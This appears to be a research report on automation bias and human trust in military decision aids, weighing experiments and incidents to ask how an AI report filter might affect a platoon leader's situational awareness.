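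The scouts wore glasses that imitated a helmet display. They searched for tanks, soldiers and land mines, each of which appeared on 30 per cent of the trials. On the other 10 per cent, a nuclear device appeared within 15 degrees of a tank or a soldier. An arrow pointed towards every tank and half the mines, and became a lock-on marker once the target was in view. Soldiers and nuclear devices never got an arrow. The experimenters told everyone that the nuclear device took priority, and made it stand out from the ground more than the other targets. While searching, the scouts also had to watch a bar on the display and press a button when it passed a mark.

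The scouts found the nuclear device 72 per cent of the time when it appeared near a soldier, who had no arrow, but only 53 per cent of the time when it appeared near a tank with an arrow. Although the arrow was never wrong, it made them miss about one more device in every five.

The mines appeared both with and without an arrow, so comparing the two shows what the scouts gained from it. They found the cued mines much faster but no more often, since they found nearly all the mines either way. The seconds saved matter in a fight, but a platoon leader would rarely accept that trade-off.

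One feature of the design probably exaggerates how much the cueing hurt detection of the device. Scouts could report only one object per trial before the walls went dark, so anyone the arrow had led straight to the tank had no chance to keep looking. When scouts did find the device near a cued tank, they found it slightly faster than they found the cued tanks themselves. That fits the explanation that they either noticed the device on the way to the tank or never saw it. A lieutenant can keep reading after the red-bordered message, but she often has to stop for her next job, so the one-report rule may be less artificial than it looks.

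The arrow affected soldiers and civilians in the same direction, and military experience gave no visible protection. The soldiers did remember better where the targets had been, apparently because they tied them to features of the ground. With eight people in each group, only a large difference would have shown up. The participants were seated, looking at still pictures, and not under fire. The result applies best to goggles and maps that mark targets on terrain, and less well to a list of text messages, which people read instead of scanning.

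### What happens when the cue is less precise

A battlefield cue will often point slightly to one side of its target. In *Head-Up vs. Head-Down*, Yeh, Wickens and colleagues (2001) varied the precision of the cues and compared a helmet display with a handheld one. The cues still helped people find targets, and the benefit fell only slightly once the error passed 7.5 degrees, or about 105 metres at a range of 800 metres.

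Less precise cues had lowered people's trust in the automation, and after it unexpectedly failed, they spread their attention more widely on later trials. A little distrust seems to have kept them looking around. This doesn't justify degrading a filter, but an engineer could at least avoid making a rough estimate look exact. A drone detection that might be off by 200 metres shouldn't appear on the map as a sharp point.

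Yeh, Merlo and colleagues (2003), in *Head Up versus Head Down*, reported a result that favours filtering. With little else on the display, people found cued targets better with the helmet display than with the handheld one, because they didn't have to look down and up again, but the helmet display gave no advantage for uncued targets. When the experimenters added irrelevant information, people became worse at finding targets with the helmet display than with the handheld one, and the gap grew as they had more data to inspect. Irrelevant material in front of the eyes therefore hides targets too. The lieutenant with forty messages and no filter also has an attention problem, and removing the ammunition counts might help her see the noise report.

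Later experiments with augmented reality, in which the display overlays cues on the scene, included some cues that were plainly wrong. The type of cue that helped people most when it was right was also the one they were most likely to follow when it was wrong, so a better display may not remove the problem. In a 2018 paper on augmented reality, Monfort and US Army colleagues found that an imperfect system impaired some aspects of search but not others, apparently depending on the type of mistake it made.

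### Students and pilots who stopped checking

Aviation researchers have looked for errors of both omission and commission in people who work with a computer aid. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave a simulated flight task to participants who, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), were 80 student volunteers using a basic flight simulator. Half had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions, while the other half had only the flight instruments.

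The students with only the instruments performed better, by a wide margin according to Aviation Today. Those who also had the computer tended to miss events that it failed to announce, and to follow its wrong recommendations even when the instruments contradicted them.

*Automation*, a report that compares people on identical events with and without an aid, found that the aid modestly improved performance on every event where it worked. The harm is therefore confined to the failures, which suggests that Aviation Today goes too far in treating the gap as a warning about the whole design of modern cockpits. Whether the aid is worth having depends on how often it fails. Suppose an aid adds 3 percentage points to a leader's correct responses when it works and takes away 30 when it fails. She comes out ahead as long as it fails on fewer than one event in eleven. This assumes that the errors the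 aid causes are no worse than the ones it prevents, but for a platoon they could easily be worse.

The same report shows that having the aid caused errors, at least those of omission. People without an aid faced the same events and did not show the same omissions, so the aided group was not simply missing a share of events that people miss whatever equipment they have.

Professional pilots are a better comparison for lieutenants than students on a simulator, who have little to lose, and pilots make these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but those who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only afterwards, though, and careful people may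 be more likely to feel accountable in the first place. Ordering a platoon leader to take responsibility for her screen probably won't change how often she double-checks what it shows.

The pilots also tended to "remember" cues that had not been there. When asked how they had reached a decision, they described the indications they would have expected to see. This is a serious problem for any army that plans to judge a filter by interviewing its users. A lieutenant who never looked north may sincerely recall that she did, and only a recording of what she opened and when would show that she hadn't.

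People can commit an error of commission in several ways. They may not look at the other evidence. They may look at it and explain it away, much as the drone crew over Uruzgan "ignored or downplayed" the signs of who was in the convoy. Or they may look at it without taking it in, in which case a leader with access to the original reports may still learn nothing from them.

### When the crew talks less

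Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, used a simulated flight with an engine shutdown to study how computerised checklists affect decisions in the cockpit. Investigators had cited improper use of checklists in several accidents. An electronic list that keeps track of skipped items is a sensible remedy, but the researchers worried that it might solve some problems and create others.

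One of the new problems was that crews with the more automated checklist discussed less information before deciding to shut an engine down, according to later summaries of the experiment by members of the same research group. Nobody had told the crews to talk less, but they presumably had less to discuss because the checklist had already ticked its items automatically.

If a filter hides a report of an engine, a lieutenant might still learn about it by asking her sergeant "anything else?", since he may have heard the engine himself. But if her screen looks complete, she has less reason to ask, and he may assume that she already knows. She could therefore lose the sergeant's information as well as the filtered message. This is an inference from airline crews, who sit side by side and train to cross-check each other. A lieutenant and a sergeant may be fifty metres apart, so they already talk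 less and have fewer chances to notice if they stop.

### Acting on alerts and resting without them

Dividing trust in a machine into two behaviors is more helpful than treating it as one quantity, as people often do. *Effectiveness of Concurrent Performance of Military and Robotics Tasks*, an Army Research Laboratory study of simulated reconnaissance, uses researcher Joachim Meyer's distinction between compliance, which means acting when the machine gives an alert, and reliance, which means resting when it doesn't.

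On Meyer's account, false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance. After three alerts about an enemy vehicle that turns out to be a tractor, the lieutenant responds more slowly to the fourth. If she sees a truck that the software hadn't flagged, she starts watching the road herself.

Lowering a filter's alert threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* (2007), designers usually set the threshold low because they assume that a miss does more harm than a false alarm. This leads to what psychologists call the cry-wolf effect, in which people ignore alerts, even true ones, after too many false ones.

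Compliance and reliance may not be fully separate. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) asked whether false alarms are worse than misses, and in the journal version a year later they concluded that on the whole they are. Misses seemed to affect only reliance, but false alarms damaged both. That makes sense, because someone who has seen a machine raise three false alarms may also doubt it when it is quiet.

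All this assumes that people find out about the mistakes. A lieutenant whose filter withholds reports sees every false alarm on her screen but almost never sees a miss. She will therefore learn to take alerts less seriously, but she will learn nothing about how far to trust the quiet periods. After a month she may be slow to act on true alerts and still comfortable when there are none, even if the filter has missed something.

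Suppose a junior leader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a vehicle is approaching from the north. Her filter alerts her to 95 per cent of such vehicles and gives a false alert 2 per cent of the time when there is no vehicle. If it gives no alert, the chance of a vehicle falls to about 0.6 per cent, and she can reasonably turn to something else.

But the 95 per cent may hold only for vehicles that a drone can see. Suppose a vehicle is behind a wood, where people have heard it but nobody has seen it, and the filter would alert her to it 30 per cent of the time. A quiet screen then lowers the chance only from 10 per cent to about 7. If no sensor or soldier is observing the north, the chance stays at 10 per cent. Her screen looks the same in all three cases, so she cannot tell from it whether she is in the first, where resting is right, or the third, where it is reckless.

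### Why a better filter can hide more of its failures

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued in a 2010 review that complacency is mainly a matter of attention, where the standard explanation had been something like laziness. When several tasks compete for people's limited attention, they shift it away from whatever seems to be working without them. On this view, complacency and automation bias overlap, because in both a person has stopped looking at the raw information. Both experts and beginners do this. A platoon leader in contact with the enemy has more tasks competing for her attention than almost anyone in the experiments reviewed, so she should be more prone to it.

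She might still be at risk during a quiet period. David Lyell and Enrico Coiera's 2017 review of studies from medicine and other fields found automation bias even in people who had only one task, typically when the machine's answer was difficult to check. Finding a withheld report would be harder than almost any laboratory check, because she would have to radio the neighbouring platoon without anything prompting her to do so.

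The attention account also explains what is sometimes called the reliability paradox. The better an aid is, the less its user watches it, and the less likely she is to notice when it fails. Part of the reason is that people tend to miss rare events. Yeh's scouts found nearly every tank and soldier, which they expected to see, but many fewer of the nuclear devices, which were rare, even though the devices were easier to see and more important. A reliable filter's failures are also rare, so its users can miss them in the same way.

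This can make a better filter worse overall, but only within limits. Let r be the filter's recall, meaning the share of important reports it catches, and let c be the share of its misses that the leader catches herself. The share of important reports that nobody notices is then (1 − r)(1 − c). The figures below are assumptions.

| Recall of the filter | Share of its misses that the leader catches | Important reports that nobody notices, per 1,000 |
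|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 40 |
| 95% | 10% | 45 |
| 97% | 10% | 27 |
| 99% | 0% | 10 |

Raising the filter's recall from 90 to 95 per cent halves its misses, but more of them go unnoticed because the leader has almost stopped checking for them. She would benefit from the better filter only if she still caught at least 20 per cent of its misses. Above 96 per cent recall, she loses fewer reports than with the poorest filter, even if she never checks anything.

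The paradox is a good reason to be suspicious of small improvements, and of any supplier who tests the software without a person using it, but it does not justify keeping a bad filter. It also means that the danger may be greatest in the middle range of quality, where a filter is good enough that people stop checking it but not good enough to go unchecked. No experiment has established where that range lies for a platoon leader, and it would change with the terrain and the enemy.

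The table also rests on the assumption that the leader can catch a miss. She can if the filter only orders or highlights reports, because the missed report is still on her screen. If the filter withholds reports, c depends entirely on what reaches her by other routes, and for many reports c will be close to zero from the first day, however alert she is.

### Nothing on the screen contradicts a withheld report

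Later reports tend to contradict wrong advice. If the software recommends sending the reserve squad to the east road, the squad leader will arrive there and report that the road is empty. The lieutenant then knows she has to resolve the contradiction. If the software filters out a message she needed, the information she does have still agrees, so nothing prompts her to look for what is missing.

The laboratory results probably overestimate how well a junior leader would notice what a filter leaves out, even if she is much better trained than a student volunteer. In Yeh's experiment, the nuclear device was on the wall, within 15 degrees of where the scouts were about to look. The students in the flight simulator had instruments that showed the event the computer had failed to announce. Both groups could have found what they missed by looking in the right place, but a leader whose filter withholds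 a noise report can't find it anywhere on her screen.

Most experiments with modern AI have left that gap open, because wrong advice is easier to test than missing information. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists AI suggestions on mammograms, some deliberately wrong, and the wrong suggestions lowered accuracy at every level of experience. This confirms, for a newer kind of machine, what the flight simulator showed about errors of commission. But the radiologists could see the whole mammogram. To test the effect of withholding information, an experiment would have to hide part of the image and see whether anyone asked for it.

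A lieutenant can notice a missing message only if she was expecting one. Suppose the neighbouring platoon calls every half hour, even when it has seen nothing. If the 14:30 call doesn't come, she will wonder why and may pick up the radio. Soldiers have long sent these negative reports to distinguish a quiet flank from one that nobody is watching. A filter that scores messages by importance would rank "nothing seen, 14:00" low and withhold it. That message is almost always unimportant by itself, but if the filter withholds these routine calls, the lieutenant can't notice when one fails to arrive, which is a possible sign of trouble on that flank.

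## At which stage of automation does understanding fall?

Most experiments that compare types of aid indicate that people usually cope better with a machine's failure if they have been choosing their own actions. This suggests that software can sort and condense a lieutenant's reports fairly safely as long as it doesn't tell her what to do. But software that withholds a report has made part of her decision, so withholding may carry some of the same risk as recommending an action.

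### Four stages of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides the usual way to compare aids. It divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A machine can take over a little or a lot of each stage, independently of the others. An older scale, published by Sheridan and William Verplank in 1978, ranked automation on a single line of ten levels, from a person doing everything to a machine doing everything.

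A single scale from manual to automatic isn't enough to describe a system such as THAAD, which the US Army uses to intercept ballistic missiles. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes THAAD as automating much of the work of gathering and analysing information and choosing an action, while a person still controls whether the action goes ahead.

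At the road junction, gathering means collecting the drone's detections and the platoons' messages. Analysing means combining them into an estimate that the vehicle will come from the east. Choosing means deciding to put both Javelin teams on the east road, and carrying out means giving the order. The lieutenant gives the order herself, so none of the five degrees of filtering reaches the last stage.

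| Degree of filtering | Stage it resembles | What the software settles before she looks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering | Gathering, at a low level | Which report she reads first |
| Highlighting | Gathering, at a low level | Which reports stand out |
| Condensing | Analysing | Which details go into the summary |
| Withholding | Gathering, at a high level | Which reports she can do without |
| Recommending | Choosing an action | What she should do |

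Withholding comes after condensing on the five-degree scale but before it in the four-stage model. The scale ranks its degrees by how hard it would be for her to get the noise report back, while the model lists its stages in the order a person handles information.

The difference matters because the model's designers thought engineers could automate gathering and analysis to a very high level with little downside, particularly with highly reliable software. For decisions about lethal force or safety, they advised only moderate automation, with a person making the final choice. An engineer could read this advice as permission to let the software withhold as many reports as it can handle.

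### The decision inside a withholding filter

A report is relevant to a decision if it could change what the leader ought to do. Software therefore needs some assumption about the decision to identify relevant reports.

Suppose, as before, that the noise report raises the chance of a northern approach from 10 per cent to 25. The lieutenant has to decide whether to move one of her two Javelin teams. Let C be the harm if she moves a team and the vehicle comes from the east, and let L be the harm if she leaves the north uncovered and the vehicle comes that way. If p is the chance that it comes from the north, she should move the team when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, or equivalently, when p is greater than C/(C + L).

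If L is four times C, the threshold is 20 per cent. The noise report raises her estimate above that, so she should move the team. If L is only twice C, the threshold is 33 per cent, and she should keep both teams in the east whether or not she reads the report. Software that drops the report as irrelevant in effect assumes the lower value of L. Judging how bad it would be to lose the north depends on her mission, and the engineers who set the filter's threshold may never have thought about it.

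The answer can also change during the day. Suppose the company commander sends her a third Javelin team at noon. With three teams, she gives up less by moving one, and if L becomes eight times C, the threshold falls to 11 per cent. A much fainter noise would then be worth acting on, but a filter that hasn't been updated to include the third team will keep dropping such reports.

Her platoon sergeant makes the same kind of judgment when he decides which reports to pass on. But he knows about the third team, and she can tell him that she is worried about the north. An AI filter could take account of both if its engineers had built it to do so and she had a quick way to enter them.

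### Out of the loop

Researchers call people "out of the loop" when a machine performs a task for them and they no longer take an active part. If the machine fails and they have to take over, they may not know the current situation and may be out of practice.

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied this using a navigation task and an expert system, an older kind of AI that applies specialists' rules. After the expert system failed, slower decisions were associated with poorer situational awareness. People lost less awareness if they had kept more control over the task. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive thinking, in which people took in the machine's conclusions instead of working out their own.

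The loss was mainly in the second of Endsley's three levels. People still perceived the basic facts but had a weaker grasp of what those facts meant for the task. A junior leader could therefore pass a quiz on her own screen and still be out of the loop. She can read that the east is the most likely approach and repeat it to her squad leaders, but if she never worked out why, she will find it harder to judge whether an engine in the north should change her mind.

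Automation doesn't always lower awareness. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber tested thirty people on a demanding control task, and awareness was higher when the computer selected the option. A person who doesn't have to choose may have more attention left for the situation. A lieutenant could benefit in the same way, but only if moving her platoon doesn't take up the spare attention.

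### Lists and recommendations in a targeting task

The experiment most directly relevant to filtering simulated a battle. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman published it in 2007, and Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo described it again in a paper that year. The participants were students. They saw a map with enemy units, friendly battalions, artillery and a headquarters, and had to identify the most dangerous enemy unit and pick a friendly unit to engage it.

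Each student had one of four aids. The information aid listed the possible pairings of enemy and friendly units with facts such as the distance between them, and left the choice to the student. The other three were decision aids. One ranked all the pairings from best to worst, another showed only the top three, and the last showed only the best. The aids were right either 80 or 60 per cent of the time.

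When the aids were right, every type improved accuracy. The decision aids helped more than the information aid, especially when they showed only the best pairing. They also sped up decisions, which is a benefit in a fight. When the aids were wrong, accuracy fell drastically with all three decision aids but not with the information aid. The harm was greater with aids that were right 80 per cent of the time than with those right 60 per cent of the time, presumably because the students had less reason to doubt the more reliable aids.

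The ranked-list result is the most worrying for anyone designing a filter. Every possible pairing was still on the screen, and a student who disagreed with the ranking could have looked further down. Yet a bad ranking did harm, as a bad single recommendation did. Ordering therefore isn't automatically safe, even though it is the mildest of the five degrees.

That list ranked actions, whereas an ordering filter ranks reports. The lieutenant still has to decide where to position her missiles when she reads "possible vehicle, east." Having to make that decision protects her understanding less if each report has only one sensible response, because a ranked list of reports is then nearly a ranked list of actions.

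Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo suggest that the information aid did so little harm because it didn't hide the raw data and assigned no values to the options, so people still judged the options for themselves. This supports a filter that lays out reports clearly, but not one that withholds them. Withholding would count as gathering information in the four-stage model, but it lacks both features. The experiment also didn't test how people cope with a missing enemy unit.

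Crocoll and Coury found much the same in an earlier air defence experiment, in 1990. Their participants got either facts about a target's status or a recommendation about what it was. Imperfect advice hurt their performance more when it came as a recommendation.

### What eighteen experiments show together

Single experiments of this kind are small, and their results sometimes conflict. Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey therefore combined 18 of them in a 2014 meta-analysis. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation, where a higher degree meant that the machine did more within a stage or took over a later stage.

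Few of the original papers reported the size of their effects, so the four researchers worked with ranks. Within each experiment, they ranked the aids from least to most automated and the results from worst to best, treating differences that weren't statistically significant as ties. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which is +1 if the two rankings agree completely, −1 if one reverses the other and 0 if there is no relation.

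| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average tau with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situational awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

As automation increased, people did routine work better but performed worse after the automation broke down. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher trees are, the farther they fall. They found no level of automation below which routine work improved without this drawback, so they rejected the simple advice that a medium level is best.

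The evidence about awareness is weaker than the average suggests. Of the 11 experiments, five pointed to a loss of awareness, four found no effect, and two found an improvement. The average only just reached statistical significance, and the researchers urge caution about it. It also combines direct tests of what people knew with cases where the researchers inferred from people's errors that they didn't know enough. So it is fairly well established that people do worse when they have to take over from a more capable machine, but less certain that this is because they understood less.

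Onnasch and her colleagues place the critical boundary between analysing information and choosing an action. In the six experiments that compared aids on either side of it, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. They explain this by a finding from memory research that people remember better what they have produced themselves. Someone who makes the choices also keeps track of the reasons for them.

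The tau of −0.90 measures how consistently performance fell, not how far. A small drop in every experiment would give the same figure as a severe drop in every experiment. Judging by the individual results, only two of the six experiments appear to have measured what happened after a complete breakdown, and both came from Manzey's own research group in Berlin. This makes the boundary plausible, but an army shouldn't treat it as established.

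There is another reason to be careful in applying it to a platoon. In those tests the automation stopped and people had to do its job by hand. For the lieutenant, that would be like her filter going down and all forty messages appearing at once. She would know immediately, so experiments on breakdowns don't measure how well she would recover if the filter dropped a report without her knowing.

Students took part in all but four of the experiments. Three used experts in fields such as flying and air traffic control. The pattern seemed the same for them, but three experiments are too few to settle whether experience protects people.

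### The evidence from plant operators

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that the trade-off holds outside the laboratory. They studied trained plant operators working in realistic simulations and found that more automation did not bring the losses expected from the meta-analysis.

If people with real training don't show the effect, it may partly reflect students' unfamiliarity with both the task and the machine. Kaber, who ran the 1999 experiment with Endsley, has also questioned how much such models help designers. In response, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that the models may not describe how operators of complex systems behave, and that researchers should spend less time on constrained, artificial tasks.

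Wickens (2017) defended the trade-off model in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* and argued that simplifying some parts and elaborating others could answer some of Kaber's concerns. He and several colleagues later replied to Jamieson and Skraaning, arguing that the plant studies had not properly tested the lumberjack effect, partly because the studies did not measure routine performance and may have had too few participants to reveal the effect.

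A study that finds no difference is weak evidence that none exists if it could easily have missed one. But the meta-analysis drew mostly on novices, so a correlation found in their results may not hold for professionals.

A lieutenant falls somewhere between the students and the plant operators. She has trained for her job, unlike the students, but probably for much less time than a plant operator and in less stable conditions. A plant's control room also has a crew, written procedures and instruments that stay visible whatever the automation is doing. A brigade intelligence section is fairly similar. The lieutenant has a phone and a sergeant fifty metres away, so the plant results are less reassuring for her than for her brigade's staff.

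### AI that proposes courses of action

Armies are now trying language models for work beyond the boundary that Onnasch and her colleagues drew. Colonel Bell's brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used AI on its spot reports at Fort Polk but decided against letting it develop courses of action. His reason, quoted in Breaking Defense, was that language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space". He wanted a skilled staff to do that part of the planning.

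Bell objected to the quality of the advice, not to its effect on his staff's understanding. If a later model handles terrain well, his objection disappears, but the lumberjack effect would still be a concern, perhaps a greater one, because people check advice less when it is usually good.

His brigade nevertheless ended up with a sensible division of labour. The AI helped the staff issue a warning order, which gives units early notice of a mission, within half an hour of receiving the division's order. The officers spent the time they saved on war-gaming. Bell thought AI could also help test courses of action before a fight, so that people would devise the plan and AI would look for weaknesses in it. Onnasch and her colleagues recommend a similar arrangement, in which people keep some part in choosing what to do if recovery from failure matters. However, nobody measured what Bell's staff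 understood.

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a wargame set in the Pacific, held at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025, in which a team let a language model propose a plan first. The organisers initially discouraged the team from using AI. Once they allowed it, the team immediately asked Donovan, a military system from Scale AI running GPT-4o, for solutions. Donovan's plan looked reasonable but ignored resource limits.

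About thirty minutes into the game, the players realised that the plan wouldn't work. One of them still deferred to it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf judge that the plan had anchored the team's thinking, delayed necessary changes and nearly made it lose the game. This is a striking error of commission because the player had the contradicting evidence in front of him. The team did find the flaw, but it had several officers and half an hour, whereas a lieutenant might be alone with one recommendation and have one minute to assess it.

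An exercise at the college on 1 July went differently. Army strategists in training had to propose American policy after a Chinese cyber-attack, again with Donovan's help. Their final proposal was much less aggressive than the AI's first suggestion, so they hadn't simply adopted its advice. But the lead facilitator noticed that neither the students nor the AI had mentioned Taiwan.

Wilcox and Metcalf blame the way such models reason from patterns in existing data. A simpler explanation is that nothing in the scenario or the students' papers mentioned Taiwan, so the model was unlikely to bring it up. Either way, the students got no help with what they had overlooked. Similarly, a lieutenant who asks only about the east road could hear nothing about the north.

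Wilcox and Metcalf's evidence is anecdotal, as they acknowledge. GPT-4o was also an older model. Newer ones may well make fewer mistakes about resources, but the player's deference is harder to fix with a better model.

COA-GPT, the planning system the Army tried at Fort Irwin, also belongs to this stage. DVIDS describes an interface that lets leaders convey their intent by drawing on a shared map, which might avoid some of the trouble language models have with terrain. Its release gives no results from the trial. The Army Research Laboratory, which built the system, intends to study how generative AI changes planning staffs' work and which new skills planners will need.

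It would be worth checking in that research whether people still perform worse when they and the computer generate options together than when either does so alone, as Endsley and Kaber found in their 1999 experiment. Their computer was very different from a language model, so the result may not hold. But a team that wants to show the value of humans and machines planning together should compare the two working together with each working alone.

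In a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), the US Air Force has been testing software that recommends options to battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. Its public statements about DASH emphasise how quickly the software produces options and how many are usable. Both measure routine performance, and a strong aid should do well on that, judging by almost every study in this field.

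To learn how such an aid affects understanding, the Air Force would have to let battle managers get comfortable with it, then have it give a plausible but wrong recommendation in one run and switch it off in another. It could record how long they took to notice the error or recover from the loss, and ask them at that moment where the enemy was and what he would do next. A test of a platoon leader's filter should add a third run that withholds one important report while everything else keeps working.

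## Do soldiers trust these systems too much or too little?

Soldiers sometimes trust these systems too much and sometimes too little, in some cases with very similar equipment. In the best recent experiment, future US Army officers followed an AI's wrong advice less than half as often as civilians of about the same age. In another, Australian officer cadets made much the same decisions with AI labels as without them. Both results are mildly reassuring about the risk of soldiers acting on a system's wrong advice, but they don't apply directly to a filter that withholds reports, because the participants always had a picture to look at.

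### Patriot in 2003 and the USS Vincennes in 1988

The usual examples of too much trust and too little are two wartime disasters, one involving the US Army's Patriot and the other the US Navy's Aegis. Both are air defence systems that track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide missiles against them. Crews can run either one manually, automatically or somewhere in between. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a brief from a Georgetown University research centre, compares how the two services used them.

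During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units twice misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. The Army's written guidance made automatic engagement the default because a crew has very little time to stop a ballistic missile. Critics said the training consisted of "rote drills", and Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War gave crews another reason not to question the system. In some of the 2003 incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the engagement, as that mode requires.

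This is an error of commission, and having a person in the loop didn't prevent it. The crews' attitudes were only part of the cause. They were doing what the Army had taught them, and a 2005 Defense Science Board review also found fault with the protocols, displays and software. The same could happen with an AI filter if a battalion tells its platoon leaders to treat the filtered map as the true picture, because a lieutenant who overtrusts it would then be following orders.

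In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian vessels in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. According to the brief, the ship's Aegis combat system worked correctly and identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one.

The Navy's official inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports a narrower claim. It found that the ship's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian transponder code. It also suggested that stress played a major part, and that the crew had unconsciously made the data fit the attack they expected. But people still have to interpret height and a transponder code. According to the brief's own table, Aegis operators assign an identity to each radar track themselves unless they have switched on automatic rules, so it is doubtful that Aegis ever identified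 the aircraft as civilian and the crew rejected that.

The crew of the Vincennes may have misread Aegis rather than distrusted it, although people often cite the case as algorithm aversion. According to the brief, the crew "did not seem to recognize the information". If so, telling them to trust Aegis more would have done little good, since they thought they were reporting what it showed. A lieutenant who expects a vehicle from the east could misread a report about the north in the same way, even if the filter put it at the top of her screen.

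Neither case shows how common these faults are. Nobody writes a case study about a crew that checked the screen and held its fire.

### The West Point experiment

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) measured how often people follow wrong advice by using a task in which the researchers knew when the advice was wrong. They gave the task in May 2025 to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, whose graduates become second lieutenants. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022, all aged 25 or under with some university education.

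Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each one belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, based on the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a limit of seven or ten seconds. In the five easier rounds, all three features were partly obscured but could still be checked. In the five harder ones, one feature was completely hidden.

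In each round, participants first gave their own answer. In about eight rounds in nine, they then received a recommendation of "friendly" or "enemy" from either an AI or a human analyst, and could keep their answer or change it. In the other rounds they got no advice, and their first answer was final. Participants read either that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or that it was still being tested and trained. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right.

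The main results come from the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could see that the advice was wrong if they checked.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| All rounds, whether the advice was right or wrong | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Kept their answer after right advice, which the paper calls aversion | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
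| Adjusted chance of following the advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

After adjustment for age, sex, AI background, trust in AI and practice scores, cadets followed the AI about one time in twelve when it was wrong, compared with nearly one time in five for civilians.

### What the percentages count

The 3.9 and 8.3 per cent describe the same behaviour but are calculated from different totals. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and an AI advised them in about 44 per cent of rounds, or about 519. So the 516 rounds used for the 3.9 per cent must be nearly all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right and nobody could be misled. If half the advice was right, dividing the 20 errors by 258 gives 7.8 per cent, close to the adjusted 8.3. Halving the total in the same way raises the public's figure from 9 to 18 per cent. The higher figure for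 each group is the relevant one for a commander who wants to know what happens when the AI is wrong.

Even this comparison may understate how much better the cadets did. With only two possible answers, wrong advice can mislead only someone whose first answer was right. The cadets had been right in 77 per cent of the practice rounds and the public in 52 per cent, so the cadets probably began with more right answers, yet they abandoned fewer of them after wrong advice.

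The figures for algorithm aversion are much less useful. The paper concludes from them that both groups reject right advice far more often than they accept wrong advice. It describes the analysis as covering rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the totals don't fit that description. Together, the two groups had 2,108 easier rounds with AI advice, and the adjusted estimate used 870 rounds with wrong advice. That leaves at most 1,238 rounds with right advice, and the paper counts 947 of those, or 76 per cent, as aversion. If the participant's first answer was wrong in all 947, then at least three-quarters of first answers in rounds with right advice were wrong, although guessing would get half of them right.

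The count therefore almost certainly includes people who already agreed with the AI. A cadet who answers "friendly" and keeps that answer after the AI gives the same one hasn't rejected the AI's advice. Kahn and colleagues warn that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer, but counting people who agreed with the AI is a further problem.

We can only guess at real aversion among the cadets. If 258 of their rounds had right advice, and their first answers were wrong as often as in practice (23 per cent of the time), they would have had about 59 wrong answers to correct. They kept their answer in 229 rounds, so they would have changed it in 29 and refused right advice about half the time when they needed it. This estimate is fragile, since ten more or fewer rounds with right advice would move it by about 15 percentage points.

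The nearly identical rates, 44.4 and 45.1 per cent, also do not show that the two groups were equally averse. The public was probably wrong more often at first, so more of the answers it kept were probably wrong. The cadets may well have been less averse, as the researchers had predicted before they rejected the idea based on these figures.

### Did training make the difference?

Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training probably helped, but say they cannot prove it. The academy teaches every cadet about AI and made "The Human and the Machine" its theme for 2024–25. The cadets scored nearly twice as high as the public on knowledge of AI. They were also more sceptical. Slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while far more of the public agreed than disagreed.

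The study's own statistics weaken this explanation. In the adjusted analysis, being a West Point cadet predicted fewer errors, but a person's background in AI did not. Something about the cadets led them to make fewer errors, and the index of AI knowledge, familiarity and experience didn't measure it.

Skill at the task could explain the difference. The public's practice score of 52 per cent is barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has little to lose by taking advice. But practice scores didn't predict errors in the adjusted analysis, though five practice rounds are only a crude measure of skill.

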